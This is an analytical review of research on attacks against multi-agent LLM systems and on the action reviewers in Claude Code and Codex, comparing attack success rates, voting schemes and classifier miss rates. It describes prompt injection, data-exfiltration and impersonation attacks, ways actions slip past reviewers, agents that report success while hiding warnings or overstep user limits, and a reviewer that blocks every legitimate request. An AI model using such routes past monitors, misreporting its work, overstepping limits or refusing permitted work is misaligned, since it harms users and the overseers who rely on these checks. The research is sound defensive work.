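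Summaries seem especially likely to drop information that only one agent provided. In an example from *AgentCollabBench* (2026), one of two agents reported that software images must come from an approved private registry, and labelled this rule a critical security constraint. The agent that merged the two reports produced a complete plan without the rule. A reviewer would need the original reports to notice the omission.

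Longer chains make the loss worse. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models on passing along rules they had worked out themselves. Most of the loss came from summarizing earlier summaries, and it went away when each summary drew on the full record. The tests covered ordinary work, but the same reason for letting each agent read the full record applies to a pipeline under attack.

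Telling sub-agents to report more may not help much. In *Lost in Delegation*, a sub-agent couldn't open a World Bank page and didn't mention it, so the orchestrator kept asking for the same page. Instructing sub-agents to report such failures brought only limited gains. Including evidence in the reports does appear to help. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) removed parts of its sub-agents' reports one at a time, and leaving out the supporting observations lowered task success more than leaving out the progress summary or the sub-agent's request. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) reports that passing on a measure of uncertainty made every model it tested less overconfident about earlier agents' work.

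### From fictional questions to real work

Two-option questions about invented facts suit this kind of experiment because the right answer is never in dispute and every condition can use the same 180 items. They also make the attacker's job easier to define than usual, since there is only one wrong answer to promote and accepting it has no consequences that might make an agent hesitate. The main results come from one type of archive, with one run per fact. A small replication with an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive had similar results. None of 59 runs went wrong when the orchestrator read the files, compared with 32 of 60 when it delegated.

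However, the attack did not work in a code repository. Wang and Mannby say this is because checking a claim there takes a single search. This may be their most relevant result for software pipelines, though they give it only one sentence. It suggests that the effect's size depends heavily on how easily an orchestrator can check a report, so the error rates from the fictional archive shouldn't be applied to coding work.

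Studies in more realistic settings confirm that the route exists but don't measure how much delegation adds to it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, added a short text to one page that research agents often retrieve for a topic. The agents cited the attacker's text in 38–51% of their reports, and simple checks for anomalies in the pages or the reports didn't reliably catch it. In an experiment from *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), a coding agent recognised malicious code and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator. The warning was lost, as in the treaty example, and the orchestrator ordered the code to run.

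How many real systems are exposed depends on which model does the reading. Wang and Mannby write that each product starts the weaker sub-agents by default, which isn't accurate for current versions. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude Code's file-exploring sub-agent always ran on Haiku until version 2.1.198, when it began to use the main conversation's model. Users can still choose Haiku to save money, and Anthropic notes that Claude can also pick a model when it starts a sub-agent.

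Codex sub-agents also use the main agent's model by default. But OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6-terra for exploration, read-heavy scans and reviewing large files, with condensed results going back to the main agent. This pairing raised harmful revisions from 0 to 44 out of 180 with the expert's note. OpenAI's sample configuration for reviewing code changes also uses GPT-5.6-terra as the reviewer, whose instructions include looking for security problems.

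## Single agents compared with multi-agent systems under attack

Developers often test a model on its own and then build a pipeline from several copies of it, where the test result may not hold. Opus 5 almost never accepted the combined forgeries in Wang and Mannby's archive as genuine until a weaker model did its reading. To find out how often this happens, researchers need to run the same attack on one agent and on several, with the same model, inputs and attacker's goal. Few studies meet all these conditions, and their results conflict on whether multi-agent systems are more or less vulnerable than single agents.

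### One trader or several

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that decide once a day whether to buy, sell or hold an asset. The tests used data on Bitcoin and the shares of four large American companies over 61 trading days in early 2026. In each multi-agent system, one analyst read market data, one read social media and one read news.

The systems differed in how they turned the three reports into a decision. In the centralised system, a decision agent combined them. The linear system first passed the reports along a chain, and in the hybrid system each analyst revised its report after reading the others'. The decentralised system had no decision agent and took a majority vote.

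Na and colleagues tried to make the system buy by replacing a tenth of the news articles with false ones, adding hidden instructions to a tenth of the social media posts, or altering the market analyst's prompt. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of days on which the attack changed the system's decision to "buy", excluding days when it would have bought anyway. The multi-agent averages are simple averages of the published results.

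| System | False news, GPT-4.1 | Injected posts, GPT-4.1 | Altered prompt, GPT-4.1 | Average, GPT-4.1 | Average, Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | – | – | 70.2% | 87.9% |
| Centralised | 23.6% | 33.2% | 61.6% | 39.5% | 82.2% |
| Linear | 41.6% | 44.8% | 57.8% | 48.1% | 65.0% |
| Hybrid | 14.2% | 28.1% | 45.1% | 29.1% | 70.5% |
| Decentralised | 44.2% | 51.2% | 9.5% | 35.0% | 60.1% |

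Every multi-agent system had a lower average across the three attacks than the single agent with the same backbone and inputs. But the attack that alters an agent's prompt probably isn't a fair comparison, because changing the only agent's prompt gives the attacker control of the whole system. Na and colleagues report only the average for the single agent, so readers can't tell how much this attack affected it.

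Even if altering the single agent's prompt always worked, the two attacks through content would have to succeed about 55% of the time on average with GPT-4.1 to give 70.2% overall. That is still higher than in any of the multi-agent systems, where they averaged 21% to 48%. With Qwen they would average about 82%, slightly below the hybrid system's 86%. The prompt attack therefore can't fully explain the GPT-4.1 result, but it might explain the Qwen result. Qwen's decision without an attack was also "buy" so often that each multi-agent system had only 45 to 106 decisions, out of about 300, for the attacker to change. Na and colleagues report no single-agent baseline for attacks that aim at "sell".

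The hybrid system comes closest to having a review step, because each analyst reconsiders its report after seeing the others'. With GPT-4.1, false news meant to cause a sale succeeded 1.7% of the time in the hybrid system and 5.6% in the centralised one. With Qwen, it succeeded 29.0% of the time in the hybrid system and 16.7% in the centralised one. Na and colleagues think the review spread the false report, because Qwen's analysts adopted it when they revised their own.

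### When a majority vote stops helping

With three analysts, two votes decide. Let n be the number of voters, m the number that the attack has misled into voting for its target, and h the number of honest voters who choose that target anyway. The attack succeeds if

m + h > n/2

An attack that misleads one of three analysts succeeds only if at least one honest analyst already favours the attacker's target. With GPT-4.1 and a target of "buy", at least one honest analyst already favoured buying on 44.6% of the days that counted, and false news succeeded on 44.2%. When the target was "sell", false news succeeded on only 0.7% of days, presumably because the honest analysts seldom favoured selling.

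Once the attack has misled two of the three analysts, the remaining honest vote can't change the result. When Na and colleagues attacked two analysts at once, the ASR rose to 68.7% for both false news and injected posts. It stayed below 100% because an attacked analyst doesn't always vote as the attacker wants. Altered prompts were especially unreliable in the voting system, where attacking a second analyst raised their ASR only from 9.5% to 12.9%.

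Without an attack, the voting system chose "hold" 96% of the time because the analysts rarely agreed on a trade. It still had the best simulated returns, about 12 percentage points above simply keeping the assets, but each of the two attacks through content erased nearly all of that lead. The centralised system lost 4.0 points to false news and 1.5 to injected posts. An ASR counts every changed decision equally, so it doesn't measure how much return each system can lose.

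The same arithmetic applies to three reviewers voting on a code change. A reviewer who would have approved the bad change anyway gives the attacker a vote. Requiring all three to approve would solve that problem, but one misled reviewer could then block every legitimate change.

Older research on distributed computing gives stricter thresholds. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a group whose members must agree by exchanging messages needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f that may behave in any way, so a group of three can't safely tolerate even one. If a trusted program counts the votes, three members can tolerate one, provided the two honest members agree. When honest members start out divided, the classical guarantee is only that they reach the same decision, which may be the attacker's.

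Language-model agents also fit the assumptions behind these thresholds poorly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the standard model assumes a fixed, known number of faulty members, whereas an injection can spread from agent to agent while the system runs.

An attacker may also find it easier to prevent a decision than to steer it. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), eight honest agents tried to reach agreement in a group that included one to four malicious agents. The malicious agents rarely got the group to agree on an invalid value, but they often prevented any agreement. In a pipeline that releases code only after the agents reach a decision, a stalled vote blocks legitimate code as well as harmful code.

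### A database agent with more agents around it

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) attacked an agent that answers questions about a company's employees from a database. To get the employees' social security numbers, the attacker plants text in a public table and waits for somebody with access to the private table to ask a question that makes the agent read the planted text.

Naik and colleagues tested the database agent alone, then put an orchestrator between it and the user, then added an e-mail agent, and finally added agents for reports and scheduling. In the third setup, they ran each of five models 3,000 times. They published the number of queries needed for one successful attack, rounded up. The table converts these numbers into approximate success rates, averaged over three database sizes, for attackers who don't know how the database is organised. Because of the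 rounding, the true rates are slightly higher.

| Model | Database agent alone | With orchestrator | With orchestrator and e-mail agent | With two more agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.9% | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.4% | 2.7% | 5.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

Naik and colleagues calculate that even an attack that succeeds in only one of every 500 queries could leak the data of a 100-person company within five days.

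They conclude that safety in a single-agent setting doesn't indicate safety in a multi-agent one, because most models showed no consistent pattern across the four versions. But the attacker's goal also changed after the second version. The first two versions had no e-mail agent, so the attacker tried to get the private data copied into the public table. In the last two, the attacker tried to get it sent to an outside address.

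This change had a large effect on the results for Claude Sonnet 4. When the attacker knew the database's organisation, the attack succeeded about 8% of the time against the agent alone and 10% with an orchestrator, but never in the two versions with an e-mail agent. Sonnet 4's database agent usually flagged the planted text as suspicious if the text mentioned an e-mail address. Naik and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training covered phishing. Testing an attack with the e-mail goal on a single agent might have predicted this result well.

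Comparing the first two versions is fairer, because they share a goal and differ only in the orchestrator. Five models, three database sizes and both kinds of attacker give 30 such pairs. The attack succeeded more often with the orchestrator in 23 pairs, less often in five and equally often in two. Many of the differences are tiny and based on only a few successes, but GPT-4.1's attack success rate in the table rose about fourfold, and the overall direction is more consistent than Naik and colleagues suggest. Adding the last two agents, which also left the goal unchanged, had no clear effect.

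The single-agent test was also a fair guide to which models were riskiest, though it couldn't predict their actual rates. GPT-4.1-mini has the highest rate in every column of the table, and o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 always have the two lowest.

A strong model's resistance to attack does not predict what happens when a system combines it with weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked data by e-mail when it filled every role. With Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini in the other roles, the attack succeeded within only 6 to 16 queries, because GPT-4.1-mini reworded the planted instructions in a way that hid their purpose.

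### The pipeline or the model

Bappy and colleagues make the strongest claim about structure, concluding from 1,080 attack runs on their ten-agent pipeline that vulnerability is "fundamentally an architectural property". They ran the same pipeline on GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, and the attack success rate varied more between types of attack than between models.

| Attack | ASR across the three models | Counts as a success if |
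|---|---|---|
| Injection in retrieved content | 61–72% | it passes two handoffs without a flag |
| False plans and false review verdicts | 79–83% | the orchestrator accepts them without verification |
| False signals that the job is finished | 81–86% | the agents carry out less than half the plan |
| Impersonating an agent | 76–78% | later agents accept and forward its content |

Each attack has its own definition of success, given in the last column, so some of the variation in ASR between attacks may come from the definitions. The paper also contradicts itself. It calls injection in retrieved content the most effective attack, although that attack has the lowest ASR. It gives the largest gap between models as 7 percentage points, but the first row shows a gap of 11. It reports 1,080 runs, but the stated numbers of tasks, attack variants and models multiply to 720.

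A larger problem is that all three models ran in the same pipeline. Their results may be similar because the pipeline matters most, or because the models are about equally easy to mislead. Measuring the effect of the architecture requires comparing at least two architectures.

Bappy and colleagues also argue formally that replacing the model would not change an attack's chance of success. They define that chance as the probability that a message between two agents breaks a security rule, such as the rule that retrieved data mustn't act as an instruction, and their formula contains no term for the model. But the probability still depends on the model, because the models write the messages. A model that refuses a planted instruction sends a different message from one that obeys it.

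Impersonation lowered the accuracy of the final answers less than the other attacks did. Bappy and colleagues credit the review agents further down the pipeline, which may have stopped some of the damage. The impersonators' content may also have been less harmful to the answers.

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) varied both the architecture and the model. Their attacker is a user who openly asks for something harmful, so the results may not apply to prompt injections. In browser tasks, GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful requests when working alone and 38% when an orchestrator divided the work between two specialists. The same change raised the rate from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% for Llama 70B. But the rate never exceeded 3% for GPT-5.4 or 7% for Claude Sonnet 4, whatever the arrangement.

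Architecture therefore made a large difference for models that were easy to misuse, but very little for the two that weren't. This contradicts the idea that changing the model doesn't affect an attack's success.

One arrangement, used for programming requests, was a chain of agents that designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the code. With GPT-4o, it completed 42.5% of the harmful requests, compared with 9.4% for a single agent, and was the worst arrangement tested. Hagag and colleagues think the chain resembled ordinary engineering so closely that harmful requests looked like legitimate specifications by the time they reached the later agents. The reviewer did ordinary software work, though, and the study didn't test agents meant to watch for misuse.

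### An attacker inside the system

An attacker who already controls one agent still has to get the others to act. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) presents BAD-ACTS, a benchmark for this case with 238 harmful actions in five settings, including travel booking and programming. The attacker's agent continues in its normal role while it tries to persuade the others to do something it can't do itself, such as delete a file or make a purchase.

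Every agent took a turn as the attacker, and an action counted as achieved if any of them succeeded. The ASR therefore describes an attacker who controls the most useful agent for each action. The table compares this attacker with two weaker ones, one who adds an instruction to the user's request and one who puts an instruction in a tool's output.

| Attacker controls | Llama-70B | Mistral Nemo | Command-R | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
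|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent | 82% | 59% | 49% | 71% | 40% |
| The user's request | 64% | 58% | 36% | 60% | 41% |
| A tool's output | 31% | 38% | 14% | 59% | 38% |

Nöther and colleagues conclude that agents are much better at manipulation than fixed injections. But the comparison favours the agents, because an agent could respond to the others over as many as 50 turns, while each injection was a single fixed message. A skilled outside attacker might do better than the lower rows suggest. For Qwen3, controlling an agent brought no clear advantage over injections.

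They also find that more capable models are less secure, with an ASR of 76% for GPT-4.1 and 62% for GPT-4o-mini. But the attacker's agent ran on the same model as its targets, so a more capable model also made the attacker more persuasive. Separating the target's vulnerability from the attacker's persuasiveness would require keeping the attacker's model fixed.

Nöther and colleagues then added a Guardian Agent, which reads the messages between agents and ends the run if it flags an agent as working for an attacker. In relative terms, it cut the ASR by 63% with Mistral Nemo, 55% with Llama-70B, 30% with Command-R and 27% with GPT-4.1. For GPT-4.1, this implies a fall from 76% to about 55%, so most attacks still succeeded.

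The Guardian seems to have done little harm to the systems' work when no agent was working for an attacker. In those runs, a model rated the systems' plans at 3.67 out of 5 with the Guardian and 3.56 without it. Frequent false alarms would have cut many runs short and should have lowered the score. Nöther and colleagues leave stronger attackers, built to get past such defences, to future work.

An attack's success also depends on which agent it targets. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for systems with a planner and an executor, found that attacks on the planner succeeded more often than attacks on the executor. A reviewer that makes the final decision may be an even better target. Na and colleagues tested a longer trading pipeline in which a Risk Manager has that role. Adding a false order from a superior to the Risk Manager's input changed its decision to the attacker's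 choice on 96% of days when that choice was "sell" and 99% when it was "buy". Attacks on the earlier roles succeeded 14% to 53% of the time. No other agent checked the Risk Manager's decision, so the analysts' honest work earlier in the pipeline couldn't correct it. However, the attack on the Risk Manager was also more direct and needed more access than the attacks on news and posts, so the Risk Manager's position may explain only part of the difference.

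### When more agents helped and when they hurt

Extra agents helped in the trading systems because when one analyst was attacked, the other two still had their own genuine evidence. Extra agents did harm when the division of work kept an agent from seeing why a request was suspicious. Malla and Siby (2026) provide the most direct evidence of this harm in *From Monoliths to Swarms*. They gave the same web tasks, tools and browser to a single agent and to a team of seven, and neither setup had a reviewer.

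In the phishing attack, an e-mail leads to a fake login page. In the token attack, false advice on a forum leads to the user's login session being uploaded to the attacker's site. Each figure covers 36 runs, 12 with extra security instructions and 12 with an added planning step.

| Model | Phishing, one agent | Phishing, team | Token theft, one agent | Token theft, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
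| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

A model's resistance to an attack as a single agent did not guarantee that a team of agents running it would resist too. The two most resistant single agents, GPT-5.4 on phishing and Sonnet 4.6 on token theft, lost most of their resistance when the same models ran as teams. In the phishing attack, one agent opened the page and requested a login from a second agent, which held the passwords. The second agent trusted the request and didn't check the page's address.

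Security instructions also worked better on single agents. In the token attack, the instructions made most single agents less likely to reach the malicious advice, but hardly changed how often teams reached it. Malla and Siby suggest that no agent in a team knew enough about the whole task to recognise the danger early.

Some results from Hagag and colleagues support this explanation. When GPT-4o agents worked as equals and each saw the full browser request, they completed 7% of the harmful requests, compared with 31% when an orchestrator gave the same specialists fragments of the request. The equals also completed fewer harmless tasks, 81% against 98%. With a shared memory, they completed 98% of the harmless tasks and 8% of the harmful ones. Seeing the whole request wasn't enough in programming, where the team of equals still completed 21% of the harmful requests, more than twice the single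 agent's rate.

A team can also seem safer because it works badly. GPT-5.2's team resisted token theft better than the single agent, but mostly by accident. In 22 of 26 failed attacks on the GPT teams, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed, a mistake that would also stop legitimate work.

Some attacks require more than one agent. Malla and Siby built web pages that made two agents hand a task back and forth until the system crashed. The attack worked in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2, 69% with Sonnet 4.5 and 50% with GPT-5.4, but never with Sonnet 4.6, which usually recognised the attack. Single-agent tests could not have revealed this weakness, because a single agent has no other agent to hand the task to.

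## The action reviewers in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Wang and Mannby tested with forged records, can run commands on a developer's computer. They normally ask the user before taking risky steps. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Claude Code users accepted 93% of these requests, and over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users switched the requests off. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an action reviewer that decides in the user's place, called auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex.

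Anthropic and OpenAI both want their reviewer to catch overeager behaviour as well as attacks. An overeager agent tries to help but does more than the user would allow, such as deleting a colleague's work when asked to tidy up. In an attack, someone other than the user steers the agent toward their own goal. A good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the other, because only an attacker would design an action to get past the reviewer. Anthropic tuned its reviewer to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had real examples of those.

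### What auto mode checks

A probe on Anthropic's servers scans files, web pages and command outputs for signs of prompt injection before the agent sees them. If it finds any, it adds a warning to distrust the content and return to what the user asked for. The probe cannot block the content, so the agent still receives it.

Auto mode then sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. The first tier covers actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions the user has specifically approved in advance. These run without a check. Claude Code ignores advance approvals broad enough to run arbitrary code, because the reviewer would otherwise never see those commands. The second tier is edits to files inside the project folder, which also run without a check, on the reasoning that the developer can inspect them later through version control. The third tier is everything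 else, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and starting a sub-agent. These actions go to the reviewer, which Anthropic calls the transcript classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it outputs a single token, block or allow, under instructions to err toward blocking. If it outputs allow, the action runs. If it outputs block, the classifier processes the same input again and reasons step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so Claude Code seldom runs the slower second stage.

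The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the text so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by asserting that the user had implicitly agreed earlier. The reviewers in RELAY-1 deferred to an unsupported claim of prior approval. Planted instructions arrive through tool results, so a classifier that never receives those results can't be misled by them directly. If a web page gets the agent to send passwords to a stranger, the classifier receives the attempted tool call but not the page, and no user message explains the call. Google keeps web content away from the critic in its Chrome browser for a similar reason.

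This design is meant to lower one factor in the two-factor formula, the chance that the reviewer approves an action after the agent has been misled. Anthropic tries to keep the agent and reviewer from making the same mistakes by changing what the reviewer reads, rather than by using a reviewer from another model family.

The drawback is that the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never identified, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. When Anthropic tried other inputs, adding the agent's text and the tool results made the classifier worse at recognising overeager actions. Given only tool calls, it missed the fewest of these but also blocked things that the user had plainly requested.

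### Blocked actions and sub-agents

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer route without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic describes this limit as the backstop against an agent that keeps pushing toward something the user wouldn't want. In March, a session with no user present ended at that point. Such a session now continues, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, although the blocked action still doesn't run. An unattended agent that an attacker has taken over can therefore keep trying. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

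Sub-agents need extra checks because the orchestrator's instructions look like a user's to a classifier, so any task would seem authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the sub-agent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's actual messages. It then reviews each action the sub-agent takes and, at the end, the whole series of actions, in case something the sub-agent read hijacked it. If this last review finds a problem, Claude Code passes on the sub-agent's results with a warning at the front.

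Action reviewers would probably do little against the forged records in Wang and Mannby's archive. A sub-agent misled by a forged file only reads files and writes a report, so its actions look harmless. Even when warned, the orchestrator in that study sometimes gave the forged answer.

### Auto-review and the sandbox boundary

Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands, with no network access by default. Only actions that would go beyond these limits need review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists them: commands that need wider permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the allowed folders, visits to new websites and some calls to outside tools. A person reviews these requests unless the user chooses Auto-review, which sends them to a second agent without changing the sandbox's limits.

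Codex's reviewer agent sees the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the exact action awaiting approval. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. It doesn't see the main agent's hidden reasoning. OpenAI thus gives its reviewer the agent's statements and the tool results, which Anthropic withholds from its own. These provide evidence for checking an action, but they can also expose the reviewer to text planted by an attacker.

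When the reviewer denies a request, it explains why, and Codex tells the main agent to find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. A user can overrule a denial for one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry and may deny it again. If a review times out, the action doesn't run, but Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts a missing verdict as a block because the products it tested, including Claude Code and Codex, do the same.

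### The companies' own error rates

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reviewer's workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The user would therefore be interrupted three times instead of 720.

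The next table shows both companies' results. OpenAI reports recall, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer denied, so its miss rates in the table are 100% minus recall. OpenAI's post doesn't give the sizes of its test sets.

| Reviewer | Type of action | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Ordinary | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 0.4% blocked |
| Auto mode | Overeager | 52 real actions | 17% missed |
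| Auto mode | Data theft | 1,000 synthetic attempts | 5.7% missed |
| Auto-review | Ordinary | Real requests to leave the sandbox | 0.9% denied |
| Auto-review | Overeager | Synthetic cases | 9.7% missed |
| Auto-review | Prompt injection, three categories | Synthetic cases | 0.7% missed |
| Auto-review | Prompt injection, all categories | Synthetic cases | 9.8% missed |

The figures for ordinary actions have different denominators. OpenAI's 0.9% is the share of requests reaching the reviewer that were denied, while 0.07% of all actions ended in a denial. The 99.1% approval rate that OpenAI also reports does not measure accuracy, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. Some of the denials may have been right, since the sample consisted of requests that users had approved, and users approve almost everything.

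The overeager results don't show that Codex has the better reviewer either. A 17% miss rate on 52 actions is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The test cases also came from different sources. OpenAI invented its cases, while Anthropic took its cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic's set therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

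In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

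Anthropic's 1,000 data-theft cases resemble an attack more closely. They contain no injected web pages, but the classifier wouldn't see those anyway. The 5.7% is therefore a rough estimate of the second factor in the formula for this kind of attack, if a hijacked agent would behave like the synthetic examples. In many of the examples, the theft was disguised, although Anthropic doesn't describe any as written specifically to evade this classifier.

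OpenAI's lowest miss rate, 0.7%, covers injections that make the agent run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering raises the rate to 9.8%, so the rate for those added categories alone must be higher still. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly let these actions through because it judged them not serious enough, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. If so, some of the cases belonged in the harmless set. Even so, the 99.3% recall applies to three kinds of attack, not to prompt injection in general.

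Auto mode stops an action only if both stages flag it, whereas any one of the three reviewers in RELAY-1 could hold up the code. The slow check can clear a false alarm but can't catch anything the fast check missed.

| Check | False alarms, ordinary actions | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast check, then slow check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

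If m₁ is the fast check's miss rate, and m₂ is the share of the remaining harmful actions that the slow check wrongly clears, then

overall miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

For overeager actions, 0.17 = 0.066 + 0.934 × m₂, so m₂ is about 0.11. This means the slow check lets through about one in nine of the overeager actions that the fast check caught. For data theft, it lets through about one in 25. It also removes about 95% of the false alarms. This tradeoff is reasonable for a tool that people use all day, but a company that cares more about security than convenience might prefer the fast check alone.

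### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Two independent tests found much higher miss rates than the companies' own tests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests of the kind system administrators get, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting outdated files. No attacker was involved, but the requests were vague, and the items the agent was allowed to change were next to similar ones it was not allowed to change.

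Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that went too far, or 81%. Fifty-one of the 115 were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode doesn't review. Some files in this test held the live state of a service, so editing them had the same effect as running the usual command. The agent edited the files when that command was missing and wasn't trying to avoid the classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation from September, auto mode still doesn't review edits to files in the working folder, apart from a list of protected files such as Claude Code's own settings.

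The classifier also misjudged many of the actions it did see, missing 64 of 91 harmful ones (70%) and blocking 22 of 69 harmless ones (32%). Auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%, a difference of four tasks. Ji and colleagues stress that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose requests that were hard to judge.

Yang and colleagues repeated the exercise in November with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Qwen Code, a coding agent from the developers of the Qwen models. They then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

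| Product | Forbidden actions approved | Allowed actions blocked | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Allowed actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% (19 of 52) | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% (12 of 116) | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% (15 of 49) | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, none of the three reviewers clearly distinguished allowed actions from forbidden ones. Codex's reviewer blocked 7% of the forbidden actions and 10% of the allowed ones. The reviewers' poor results were mostly due to missing information. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything its tools had returned. This table can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged the actions of its own agent and the results varied between runs. In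 three runs on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the extra sentence, none of the three agents attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs.

Yang and colleagues also tested how hiding tool results affects a reviewer. They ran several models through a common review procedure based on Qwen Code's. With the limits stated but tool results hidden, the models missed 60% of the wrongly cancelled jobs, because the command contained only a job number and the owner's name was in an earlier result. Showing them the results cut this to 4%. Hiding tool results, as Claude Code does, therefore made the review substantially worse in this test. However, none of the results contained an attacker's text, so the experiment doesn't measure how much hiding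 them helps against attack.

The problem with Codex's reviewer was instead that it approved some actions it had rated as poorly authorised. It gives separate ratings for how well the user authorised an action and how much damage the action could do. When the limits were stated, it rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as having little authorisation. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. OpenAI built Auto-review to stop serious or irreversible harm, so these approvals may reflect its policy more than a failure of judgement, though a user who had written down an explicit limit would probably still object.

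Using a stronger reviewer didn't reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 82 of Codex's 84 forbidden actions, compared with 77 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. In Claude Code, replacing Sonnet 5 with Opus 5.5 cut the misses from ten to one, but Opus 5.5 refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The change also increased the number of legitimate actions blocked, from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224.

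That separate set came from tasks with prompt injections. None of the forbidden actions in the study came from those tasks, so the reviewers had no successful injection to catch, and the study provides little evidence about attacks. On the legitimate actions, the false alarm rate was about 12% for Claude Code, 13% for Qwen Code and 0.7% for Codex.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

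By August, Anthropic had made auto mode the default mode for most of its subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers. Anthropic paid for the study and recruited 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run.

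The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The rest of the table follows from these counts and the number of disagreements, which Anthropic also gives.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A person who reviewed everything that the classifier allowed would have caught only six more commands, raising the total from 937 to 943. The testers and the classifier missed the same commands slightly more often than chance would predict, but most of the overlap arises because the testers missed nearly everything. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

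This is good evidence that a model reviews routine requests better than a bored person does, but weaker evidence that it does better than a careful one. The testers were working on someone else's task and had no code of their own to lose. A real user knows which jobs and files are theirs, information that the reviewers in Yang and colleagues' study lacked. Anthropic concedes in its March post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who examine every request, and the August post still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Neither of the two rates has a matching false alarm rate from the same study.

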